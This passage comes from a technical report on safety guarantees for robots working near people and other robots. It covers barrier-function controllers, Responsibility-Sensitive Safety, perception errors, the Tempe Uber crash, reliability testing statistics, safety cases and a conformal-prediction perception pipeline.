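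Wang, Liu and Jiang apply this to a popular controller that works like a compressed spring. A robot follows its commanded velocity until it enters a buffer zone around an obstacle or another robot. The controller then pushes it back in proportion to how far it has entered. In a simulation with three robots and ten obstacles, the robots kept their distances when the spring stiffness was 9. With a stiffness of 0.3, they came too close to obstacles, because at the minimum distance the spring pushes back at a speed of 0.22, while the commanded velocity can reach 0.3. The theorem requires a stiffness of at least 8.7 in this case.

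At a stiffness of 9, the same push is 6.7, more than 20 times the highest commanded speed. The model does not limit how fast a robot can move, but a motor does. The theorem also requires exact positions and fixed obstacles, and the obstacles must be further apart when there are more robots. With the distances used in the simulation, the required spacing grows from 1.8 for three robots to 3.2 for ten. To include a worker, engineers would need a gain for the worker, such as how far they step towards one robot when another crowds them.

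### Robots among agents that nobody controls

Dividing a constraint among agents fails if any of them doesn't enforce its part. In *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions*, Peng, Wang and colleagues proposed in March 2026 that the controlled robots compensate for agents that don't. Each robot estimates the states of all other agents from its own measurements and its neighbours' estimates. It calculates the barrier function from these estimates and subtracts an adaptive correction to keep the result always below the true value. If at least one robot keeps its corrected value non-negative, the original constraint holds.

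The theorem has five assumptions:

- The robots form a connected network, and at least one of them can measure the state of each uncontrolled agent.
- There is a limit on how strongly any agent's actions can change its state, though nobody needs to know the limit.
- The barrier function is sufficiently smooth.
- Every robot knows the function and its current value.
- All agents start in a safe state.

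Knowing the current value is a strong requirement, since for collision avoidance that value is the true distance. Peng and colleagues suggest measuring it by ultra-wideband radio, which avoids the problem of learned perception without solving it and would usually require a worker to wear a tag.

The proof also assumes that a robot always has a command that satisfies its condition. In the simulation, three controlled robots met every constraint while sharing a space with one uncontrolled robot, and all four had a top speed of 0.22 m/s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s is about seven times as fast, and a robot that slow cannot keep its distance from someone who walks towards it.

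### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Drivers avoid the boxed-in car's problem by trusting their neighbours not to swerve into them. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, formalised this kind of trust in a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Like "keep right" in the corridor, its rules restrict each driver so that every combination of permitted actions is safe. Drivers must not hit the car in front, must not cut in recklessly, must be careful where visibility is poor, and must avoid a collision if they can without causing another. They also must not insist on their right of way when someone else fails to give it.

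For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at v_r and may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, after which it brakes at b_r or harder. The front car travels at v_f and brakes at no more than b_f. With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s², the gap is 40 m.

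If all road users follow the rules, no collisions occur in the model. If only the robot follows them, it can still be in a collision, but it won't be at fault under the rules. The cars don't need to communicate, and each can check its neighbours one at a time, so computation grows only in proportion to the traffic. A regulator can also set the braking rates and response times publicly, so everyone can see what is assumed about other road users.

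But people break the rules. Suppose a driver cuts in and leaves a gap of 20 m instead of 40 m, then brakes at 8 m/s². The robot now has to brake at 5.7 m/s² to avoid a crash, even if it doesn't accelerate during its response time. The rule required only 4 m/s². On a wet road the robot may hit the other car and injure the people in both, even though under RSS the driver who cut in is to blame.

Engineers can allow for common violations of RSS's assumptions about other drivers by choosing more cautious parameter values. This lengthens the gaps between cars, which encourages more drivers to cut in. Engineers can't allow for every violation, because a car boxed in by traffic would then have no safe position on the road. Driving in dense traffic requires some trust in other drivers, so it helps to know how often they violate the assumptions, which RSS does not estimate.

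RSS guarantees the wrong property for a robot at a workbench, because it relies on duties that machinery safety does not place on the worker. The separation formula in ISO 10218 allows for a person who heads straight for the arm. A certifier would be unlikely to accept an injury on the grounds that the worker had a duty to wait.

### Different views of the same scene

Xu and colleagues' proof works because both cars in a pair calculate with the same broadcast numbers. If each relied on its own camera, the numbers would differ. At the workbench, the two grippers are 50 cm apart and may approach each other at a combined 0.4 m/s. The first arm's camera measures the distance correctly, so the arm uses half of that limit, 0.2 m/s. The second arm's camera reads 60 cm, so the arm calculates a combined limit of 0.6 m/s and uses half of that, 0.3 m/s. Their combined speed is 0.5 m/s, a quarter above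 the true limit.

If the error never exceeds 10 cm, each arm can subtract 10 cm from its reading, as a single robot would. Each arm then moves at only 0.1 m/s when its reading is correct. But if one arm doesn't detect the other at all, it doesn't limit its speed, and the other arm can limit only its own speed.

Perception errors can make robots disagree about who goes first. Suppose the robot nearer to a door has priority. One is 3.00 m away and the other 3.04 m, and each estimates both distances with an error of up to 5 cm. Each can conclude that it is nearer, so both go. A rule that a robot may go only if it estimates that it is nearer by more than 10 cm prevents this, but two robots at similar distances may then both wait. They need a message or a fixed order of priority to get moving again.

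#### People hidden from view

A camera may report no people because the area is empty or because a shelf hides them. A cautious robot therefore assumes that a person is standing just beyond the edge of the visible area, and its speed limit is calculated in the same way as for the advancing wall. A mobile robot may then drive at up to 0.96 m/s if the hidden area begins 1 m ahead, and 0.53 m/s if it begins 0.5 m ahead. These figures use the same braking and walking speeds as before and ignore delay, camera error and clearance. The calculation needs a reliable map of what the camera can't see, which a network trained only to mark people doesn't provide.

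A second robot on the other side of the shelf could report that the aisle is empty, and the first could then drive faster. Whether that speed is safe would depend on the second robot's detector and on the age of its message. In half a second, a person can walk 80 cm into an aisle that was empty when the second robot checked it.

One robot can also block another's view of a person. When the second arm reaches across the bench, it may hide the worker's hand from the first arm's camera. If engineers change the second arm's program, the first arm's camera errors can grow, even though nobody has changed the first arm. Conformal bounds calibrated with the old program then lose their guarantee. This is a form of interaction-driven shift that can happen even if the worker doesn't react to the robots.

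#### The same mistake twice

Extra cameras help less if they all run the same network. Suppose two cameras each miss a worker in one in 1,000 images. If their misses are independent, both miss the worker in one case in a million. If 30% of each camera's misses have a cause that affects both, such as an unfamiliar glove, both miss the worker in about one case in 3,300. The same holds for two robots that are each supposed to avoid a collision if the other makes a mistake.

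Robots that run identical software can also make identical decisions. In the corridor this happens to help, because two robots that each move to their own left pass each other. But the two cars facing each other in one lane would both stay or both change lanes, and collide every time.

#### Keeping the leader in view

Suganda and Hu's *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (March 2026) simulates a wheeled robot that follows another using a camera and learned perception. They guarantee that the leader stays in the follower's view and between 0.3 and 3 m away. The guarantee does not cover collisions with anything else.

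In Suganda and Hu's system, a follower uses a network to estimate the leader's direction, and the network's errors are largest near the edge of the image. They therefore divide the follower's situations into three zones, depending on how close it is to losing the leader or breaking a distance limit. Using 450 calibration runs, they set a separate error bound for each zone, with a permitted failure probability of 1% near the limits, 10% further in and 45% in the safest zone. A barrier function adds the current zone's bound to its safety margin.

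If a run passes through all three zones, the guaranteed probability that the follower keeps the leader in view throughout is

1 − (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.45) = 44%

In tests, the follower succeeded in 95 of 100 runs. The proof counts every missed bound as a failure, but a miss in the safest zone rarely has consequences. With a single strict bound for all situations, the follower succeeded in only 73 runs, because it often had no permitted command. With a controller that ignored perception error, it succeeded in four.

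As with Jahanshahi and Chen's method, the calibration runs must come from the final controller, including its error bounds. The leader also sends its commands and heading by radio, so the follower doesn't rely on its camera alone. If a second follower with the same guarantee joined the line, the two followers' permitted failure probabilities would add up to 112%, so the calculation would provide no guarantee for the group.

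### How hard is the general problem?

Even with a perfect model of every sensor and robot, finding the best decentralised controller can be extremely hard. Suppose each robot in the corridor has two possible actions and receives one of two observations after each step. Over five steps, its program must specify an action for each of 31 possible observation histories, which gives 2³¹, or about two billion, possible programs. For two robots, there are 2⁶² pairs of programs, or nearly five billion billion. Over ten steps, each robot has 1,023 histories.

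In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues studied the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which agents with a common goal each receive their own observations for a limited number of steps. They proved that deciding whether any set of programs for the agents reaches a given level of performance is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

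The proof is relevant to safety because it uses a task in which a single mistake is a failure. Each agent gets a question that the other can't see, and their answers must always be consistent with each other. If the agents could share all observations immediately, they would act as a single agent with a partial view. That single-agent problem is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly not quickly.

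Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs that run forever and receive separate inputs can jointly meet a specification.

These hardness results apply to methods that must work for every possible system, but designers can choose an easier system. Xu and colleagues' filter takes 12.6 milliseconds per step because the cars share their states and use a cautious split of each limit. A robot that stops whenever anyone comes close is even easier to verify. The hardness results explain why practical methods rely on communication, rules or caution instead of searching for the best possible independent behaviour.

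### Learned cameras and several people

The proofs and tests so far cover different parts of the problem.

| Work | Other agents | Source of positions | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | All run the same filter | Exact broadcasts | None |
| Wang, Liu and Jiang | All run the same kind of controller | Exact positions | None |
| Peng and colleagues | Some are uncontrolled | Known distances and shared estimates | None in the test |
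| Suganda and Hu | One leader that sends its commands | Learned camera, depth and radio | None |
| Huang and colleagues | A crowd that reacts | Simulator | Several, simulated |
| Thumm and colleagues (2026) | One worker | Learned cameras | One |

None of these works covers learned camera perception and several reacting people together. People's reactions may be the easier part to add, at least for a robot that can stop safely. SARA shield's no-contact proof assumes a limit on how fast people move but does not model how they react, so it extends to several workers if the filter checks the arm against each person's occupancy. The arm would stop more often, but the proof would not need the workers to cooperate. The proof would still need a correct set of positions for every worker, including one standing behind another.

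Several questions remain open for this combination:

- With N people who can hide each other from k cameras, how often per hour does a person within the protective separation distance go undetected by every camera while the robots are moving?
- If two robots measure their distance with errors of up to ε and receive messages up to τ seconds late, which ways of dividing a barrier condition leave both with a permitted command at every step, given their motor limits?
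- When two robots run copies of the same network, what share of their missed detections happens at the same time, and how much does a different sensor reduce it?
- If engineers change one robot's program by a known amount, how much can the coverage of another robot's error bounds fall before anyone recalibrates them?

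## Do guarantees for the parts add up, and how much evidence is enough?

Engineers may have an error bound for a camera, a limit on how fast a worker can move and a proof for a safety filter. To get a guarantee for the whole robot, they have to show that these are compatible and then estimate how often the combination fails.

### Contracts between components

In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a contract with two parts: an assumption A about its inputs, and a guarantee G about its outputs that holds whenever the assumption does. A chain of n components is safe if A₁ is true of the workplace, Gₙ implies the safety property, and

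Gᵢ implies Aᵢ₊₁ for every link in between

For the workbench, the contracts might be as follows.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and pose network | Bright, even light and an unobstructed view of the hand | Wrist position within 2 cm, at most 50 ms old |
| Occupancy calculation | The camera's guarantee, a wrist speed of at most 1.6 m/s and a stop within 200 ms | The wrist stays inside a 42 cm ball until the arm has stopped |
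| Brakes | A load of at most 5 kg | The arm stops within 200 ms |
| Safety filter | The occupancy and brake guarantees | The arm can always stop outside the ball |

Suppose the plant buys a new camera with an error of up to 3 cm. Every part still meets its own specification, but "within 3 cm" does not imply "within 2 cm", so the wrist may be outside the ball. Enlarging the ball to 43 cm fixes this. A mismatch in strength is harder to fix. A conformal bound that holds in 95% of cases does not imply one that always holds.

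The chain of guarantees is also circular, because the filter relies on the camera, and the camera's view of the hand depends on where the filter lets the arm go. Engineers can resolve this by induction over time, provided that each guarantee depends only on guarantees from earlier steps. The filter must then check both that the arm can stop and that its next movement leaves the hand in view. If the filter's contract omits the visibility check, the arm can block the camera's view of the hand and hit it even when every component meets its contract.

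### Safe-ROS

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a short chain of this kind, built for a wheeled robot meant to inspect nuclear sites. Unverified software navigates. A separate safety program reads the laser scanner and requests a stop when an obstacle is within 5 cm. An interceptor between the navigation software and the motors carries out the request.

The team proved that a model of the interceptor meets its contract, which requires it to output zero velocity after a stop request and otherwise pass on the navigation command unchanged. They also used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to verify the safety program. The two proofs still leave parts of the chain unproven.

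The robot is required to stop immediately, but the verified property is only that whenever the program registers "too close", it eventually registers "stopped". The tool can't express deadlines, so a stop one minute later would satisfy the property. The program also registers "stopped" by itself right after sending the stop request, so the property holds even if the request gets lost and the wheels keep turning.

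Neither proof includes a speed limit for the navigation software. A robot with the 2 m/s² brakes of the earlier wall example and a 0.1-second delay can stop within 5 cm only from speeds below 0.29 m/s. The navigation software and the safety program also shared a scanner and a computer, so if the scanner missed a glass door, both programs would miss it. Benjumea and colleagues intend to separate the two programs in a final version.

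In Benjumea and colleagues' laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. Even so, they write that their guarantees apply mainly to the safety program's internal decisions, and that the lack of compositional guarantees limits what they can claim about the whole robot.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

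The software predicted each object's path from its class and its recent positions. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the recent positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and next lane |
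| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The prediction step needed a stable class, and nothing guaranteed that the classifier would supply one. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk. The system would have passed a test that checked only whether the sensors detected her.

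The car had enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 m away and travelling at 20 m/s. Within the software's own limits on braking, it needed about 42 m to stop. When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 m remained.

The system then suppressed braking for one second, under a rule Uber had added because of false alarms. The design relied on the human operator to brake in an emergency, but the operator was looking down at a phone. The NTSB named this distraction the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

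The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency brake, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two safety systems could work separately but not together, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no rule for ranking conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement.

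Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Adding and multiplying failure probabilities

If contracts hold only with some probability, the union bound limits the chance that at least one of them fails:

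P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ)

Suppose that in a ten-second interaction, the camera's error bound fails with probability 0.1%, the forecast misses the worker with probability 0.05%, and the stop comes too late with probability 0.01%. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most their sum, 0.16%, whether or not the failures are related. However, each figure has to apply to the inputs the component gets in the running robot. If engineers calibrated the forecast on perfect motion-capture data, the 0.05% does not apply to poses from the camera.

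The same sum makes a per-step guarantee weaker over time. If each interaction fails with probability p, at least one of n interactions fails with a probability of at most np. If the failures are independent, the exact value is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each interaction independently has a probability p = 0.01% of failure and the robot has 360 interactions an hour, the probability of at least one failure is 3.5% after one hour and 25% after an eight-hour shift. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, the robot would average 72 failures.

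Redundancy would let engineers multiply small probabilities instead of adding them if the redundant parts failed independently. In an example from *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system fails if at least two give a wrong answer at once. Each version runs once a second and is wrong once in a million runs. If the errors are independent, the system fails with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

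Separate programming teams make related mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and many more errors coincided than independence would predict. Testing can reveal related mistakes in unreliable programs, but not in very reliable ones. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and a shared fault makes two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no coincident failure, and engineers who then multiplied the individual rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of several hundred. There is even less reason to expect independent failures from neural networks trained on the same images than from programs written by separate teams.

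### From coverage to failures per hour

Certifiers use rates per hour, while conformal methods give coverage per prediction. If N is the number of interactions an hour, c the coverage and s the share of misses that lead to harm, the hourly rate of harm is

N × (1 − c) × s

The table uses 360 ten-second interactions an hour and a target of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, the upper end of performance level d.

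| Coverage per interaction | Misses per hour | Largest permitted share of harmful misses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18 | 5.6 in 100 million |
| 99% | 3.6 | 28 in 100 million |
| 99.99% | 0.036 | 28 in 1 million |
| 99.9999% | 0.00036 | 2.8 in 1,000 |

At 95% coverage, fewer than about six misses in 100 million can be allowed to cause harm. At 99.99%, the robot misses once every 28 hours on average, and about one miss in 36,000 can be allowed to cause harm. Conformal prediction provides no information about the share of misses that cause harm, so engineers have to establish it separately.

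They might argue that a miss matters only if the hand is in the arm's path (1 in 100), the arm is moving fast enough to injure (1 in 10), and a backup sensor also fails (1 in 1,000). Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance that a given miss matters, which makes the overall risk low enough at 99.99% coverage but about 18 times too high at 95%.

But each fraction has to be measured among the cases that reached that step. The hand may be in the arm's path only 1% of the time overall but in 30% of misses, because the arm blocks the camera's view. The product then rises to 30 in a million, just above the limit for 99.99%.

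An assessor might also reject this kind of discount. PFHd includes every loss of the safety function, whether or not a hand is in the way. The required performance level already reflects people's exposure, so using exposure again to reduce the failure rate would count it twice. Without the discount, the robot with 95% coverage would have 18 dangerous failures an hour.

Coverage alone would meet the target only if the miss probability were at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per interaction. Calibrating to that level requires at least 360 million cases, or a million hours of recorded interactions, according to Lindemann and colleagues' formula for the smallest usable calibration set.

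### How long a test has to run

Engineers could instead run the complete robot and count dangerous failures. If these occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with confidence C that the rate is at most λ₀, a failure-free test must be long enough that a robot with rate λ₀ would pass it with a probability of only 1 − C. This gives

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ₀

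For λ₀ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and 95% confidence, T is 3.0 million hours, or 342 years for one robot running day and night. For 99.999% confidence, it is 11.5 million hours. A single dangerous failure during the test raises T at 95% confidence to 4.7 million hours.

Butler and Finelli's classic argument concerns much lower failure rates. They calculated that testing for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight would take about 10 billion hours on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They also considered whether engineers could repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, the trend would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

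Butler and Finelli classify rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour as moderate reliability, so the workbench target falls outside the range they consider hopeless. A fleet of 1,500 workbenches would accumulate 3 million hours in a working year. But those hours would count as evidence only if every bench kept the same software throughout, the work resembled later use, and somebody noticed each dangerous failure, including those that hurt nobody.

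In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Before the crash, Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles.

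Measuring the rate of more frequent events takes far less driving. In a mailing-list discussion of the report, Peter Bishop noted that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Martyn Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that this holds only if the cars encounter the same conditions as the human drivers, and equally often.

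Driverless cars have since driven distances that once seemed out of reach. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. In September 2026, Waymo reported more than 270 million driverless miles, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Waymo did not give a separate death rate, so these miles can't be compared directly with the 275 million. Most of them also came from carrying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could demonstrate before release.

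A manufacturer of robot arms could collect some evidence before relying on a camera with learned perception. The camera would run alongside a certified scanner that controlled the arm, so the camera's misses would harm nobody. But an arm controlled by a scanner keeps further away from people than one controlled by a camera, so the test would include few of the close encounters that matter most.

### Simulation, rare events and prior evidence

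In simulation, a thousand computers that each run the workbench at ten times real speed can complete 3 million test hours in under two weeks. The simulator also has the worker's true position, so it can detect misses automatically. But if reflective gloves cause a failure once in 100,000 hours and the simulator doesn't include them, the robot could pass the test and still fail ten times as often as allowed.

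Rare-event sampling reduces the testing hours needed. Engineers test dangerous situations far more often than they normally occur, then weight the results by how common those situations are. Suppose sudden reaches make up one interaction in 10,000 and cause all the failures. To stay below 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, the robot may fail in at most 28 of every million sudden reaches. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 108,000 staged reaches without a failure, or 300 hours of testing instead of 3 million.

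The saving depends on both assumptions. If sudden reaches are ten times as common as the engineers think, the failure rate can be ten times as high. If the robot also fails in one of every 360 million ordinary interactions, those failures alone use up the whole allowance. Staged reaches test the robot only in situations that somebody thought of.

Bayesian methods let earlier evidence count towards the total. Engineers begin with a probability distribution for the failure rate and update it as the test proceeds. With one convenient choice of starting distribution, the earlier evidence is worth b failure-free hours, and after T more such hours

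P(λ > λ₀) = e^(−λ₀(b + T))

If experience with a previous model counts as 2 million hours, 1 million new hours are enough for 95% confidence. However, if the new model has a different camera network, the old hours may count for almost nothing. An engineer who starts out 95% sure that the robot has no dangerous faults needs no test to reach 95% confidence, so a certifier has to examine the starting distribution as critically as the test. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

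### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. It can combine proofs, test hours and component data, which no single method above can do. A safety case for the workbench might divide the allowance of 10⁻⁶ per hour like this.

| Cause of a dangerous failure | Allowance per hour | Main evidence |
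|---|---|---|
| The relays do not cut the power | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Component failure rates and redundancy |
| Camera and second sensor both lose the worker | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Test hours and staged reaches |
| The worker exceeds 1.6 m/s near the arm | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Recordings at similar benches |
| The stop command arrives late | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Timing analysis |
| Anything not listed above | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Hazard analysis and incident reports |

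The union bound justifies adding the allowances. Broken assumptions also count as failures in the table. One hand movement above 1.6 m/s in a 40-hour week, as in the earlier example, is 125,000 times the allowed rate. The engineers would have to assume a higher speed or show that almost none of these movements can lead to an injury.

Confidence also has to be divided among the five claims. If the evidence supports each claim with 95% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 75% confidence in all five together. With 99.999% for each, it guarantees 99.995%. Testing the sensor claim directly would take 6 million hours without a failure for 95% confidence and 23 million for 99.999%.

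The argument is easier to check if few components affect safety. Johnson and Butler note in *Design for Validation* that an accurate reliability analysis is feasible only if few components interact and their failures affect each other in simple ways. A safety filter helps because the planner then needs no row in the table.

The row for unlisted causes is the hardest to support. In Tempe, it would have had to cover the system losing an object's history when the object's class changed. That is not a component failure, and no catalogue lists a failure rate for it. Benjumea and colleagues also say that their verified stop needs a full safety argument, including how the robot tolerates faults and recovers from them.

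## How close has anyone come to covering the whole chain from camera to stop?

The pipeline that Thumm and colleagues published in 2026 comes closest. It starts with camera images and ends with a braking arm, and the team calculated that it fails dangerously at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, just within the limit for performance level d. Two other recent systems cover parts of the problem it leaves open. One ran in a working factory, and the other uses redundant computers. Several companies sell certified 3D sensors that can stop a robot, but their ratings cover a simpler task.

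### From two images to a stop

Thumm and colleagues adapted the network that marks the worker's joints in the two camera images so that it also estimates a covariance for each mark. This small matrix describes how large the error is likely to be in each direction. When the pipeline triangulates two marks into a point in space, it converts their covariances into one for that point. The forecasting network takes these covariances and the last 50 poses and predicts a covariance for every joint in each of the next ten poses. Because hidden joints are rare in the training data but dangerous in use, the team gave uncertain inputs extra weight in training.

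The predicted covariances are themselves estimates, so the team calibrates them with conformal prediction. For each joint and each future step, the score is

score = ‖true position − predicted position‖ / √λ

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the predicted covariance. √λ is therefore the standard deviation in the most uncertain direction. The threshold α is chosen to cover 99.99% of cases, and the joint gets a sphere of radius α√λ around its predicted position. A joint that the network is unsure about gets a larger sphere. If the errors followed a normal distribution with the predicted covariance, α would be about 4.6. After calibration, the typical sphere was about twice that wide.

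The forecast has one pose every 40 milliseconds. For moments in between, the pipeline enlarges the spheres at 2 m/s, adding at most 8 cm. It then joins neighbouring spheres into capsules, so a forearm becomes a capsule from wrist to elbow with the thickness of an arm added. SARA shield treats these capsules as the space the person could occupy and lets the robot arm move only if it can still stop without contact.

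One monitor checks the images for out-of-distribution inputs, and another checks the sequence of poses. Each forecast needs 50 poses in a row, so if the pipeline discarded flagged images, a 5% flag rate would leave 92.3% of forecasts missing. The pipeline instead fills each gap with the pose it had predicted for that moment. It accepts a new forecast only if the pose monitor raises no flag and the last three poses came from images. Otherwise it continues with the previous forecast, which runs out after 0.4 seconds.

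### The hourly calculation

A prediction failure occurs when at least one joint is outside its sphere at one of the ten future steps. A dangerous failure is a contact that the safety check had ruled out. If the robot's own motion is modelled correctly, this can happen only after a prediction failure, so

PFHd ≤ N × p_F × p_C

Here N is the number of safety checks per hour, p_F is an upper bound on the probability of a prediction failure, and p_C is an upper bound on the probability that such a failure leads to a dangerous contact.

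The robot runs a check every 4 milliseconds, so N is 900,000. To find p_F, the team tested the pipeline on recordings of a person left out of training and calibration. In 436 forecasts, at least one joint was outside its sphere. After allowing for the overlap between successive forecasts, the team put p_F at 1.3%.

To find p_C, a program replayed the failed forecasts 265 billion times. Each time, it placed the person at a random position and angle around the robot, at a random moment in a recorded pick-and-place motion. Four placements led to a dangerous contact. At the required confidence, this gives a p_C of about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹, more than five times the observed frequency. The result is

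900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

with 99.999% confidence. Up to 11,700 checks an hour may use a failed forecast, so the low rate depends mostly on p_C. At most one failed forecast in 12 billion may lead to contact.

The team ran the same calculation for three other ways of choosing the spheres.

| Method | Median volume | 95th percentile | Joint positions missed | Dangerous contacts simulated | PFHd at most |
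|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pose from cameras, then 2 m/s in any direction (ISO 13855) | 0.686 m³ | 3.24 m³ | 0.0005% | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Forecast with one threshold for all joints and steps | 0.413 m³ | 6.35 m³ | 0.0001% | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Forecast with separate thresholds | 0.090 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 0.016% | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Forecast without calibration | 0.011 m³ | 0.17 m³ | 0.68% | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

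The uncalibrated version could cause a dangerous contact as often as every 62 hours. Calibration doubled the typical radius and reduced the bound on the rate of dangerous contacts by a factor of about 17,000.

Thumm and colleagues emphasise that their spheres have a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those of the ISO model. The radius only about halves, from 55 cm for a sphere of 0.686 m³ to 28 cm for one of 0.090 m³. The arm can therefore work about twice as close to the person, but the failure bound is about six times as high.

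### Would the figure hold at a workbench?

The simulated person is always within 10 m of the robot but is in its path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. A worker at a bench could be in its path for the whole hour, 26 times as long. If dangerous contacts increased in proportion, the bound would rise to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ (level a). The single-threshold version would stay within level d, at 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. It may be the better choice for a bench, although its largest spheres are more than a metre in radius and would often stop the arm. In any case, an assessor might not accept a bound that has been reduced to reflect how little time a person spends in the robot's path.

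All the test movements came from one person in Human3.6M, a public dataset of recorded human motion, and the calibration data came from half of another person's recordings. The spheres missed 0.016% of joint positions, above the 0.01% target, even though the calibration and test data came from the same dataset.

The 265 billion placements add no new people or movements. Each failed forecast appears about 600 million times on average, so the simulation measures very precisely how dangerous those 436 failures are. But the 99.999% confidence doesn't account for a new kind of failure, with a hand far outside its sphere, that could be more dangerous than all of them. The result also has little margin, since a fifth dangerous contact in the same number of placements would have raised the bound to about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, just outside level d.

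The team removed all test movements faster than 2 m/s because ISO 13855 assumes they don't occur. This makes the comparison with the ISO model fair, but it excludes the movements that are probably hardest to predict. The recordings also contain no robot, so the person never reacts to the arm and the arm never blocks the camera's view.

The pipeline assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, so it doesn't calculate any spheres for a second person who reaches in from the side. Thumm and colleagues defer handling people who enter or leave the workspace to future work.

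Another gap is that the team did not calibrate the spheres for reused forecasts. In the test of the full pipeline, a new forecast passed both checks in only 74.7% of time steps. In the rest, the robot had to rely on an older forecast or had none. The monitors also flagged only two of the 436 failed forecasts. They had performed almost perfectly in separate tests, but the unfamiliar movements in those tests were ordinary ones with the time steps shuffled, and the unfamiliar images showed tigers, which look much less like the training data than a worker in reflective gloves does.

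A forecast takes a median of 66 milliseconds, so the first of its ten poses, predicted for 40 milliseconds ahead, is already in the past when the forecast is ready. A new image arrives every 40 milliseconds, so the computer has to process several at once to keep up. The slowest stage, the image monitor, takes 36 milliseconds, which leaves little slack even on a fast desktop computer. The hourly formula has no term for late forecasts, and the team lists real-time guarantees as future work.

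Thumm and colleagues say that their bound is necessary but not sufficient for level d, because ISO 13849-1 has other requirements. The pipeline has a single channel, so it can't meet category 3 on its own. Perception errors account for 95% of the dangerous failures allowed per hour at level d, which leaves 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the cameras, computer, relays and brakes.

The team also tried the pipeline on a Franka arm. In every test, the arm stopped before the operator could reach it, but the paper doesn't give the number of tests. This setup took depth from a depth camera instead of triangulating two images, so the hourly figure doesn't apply to it.

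### A stop zone that moves with the arm

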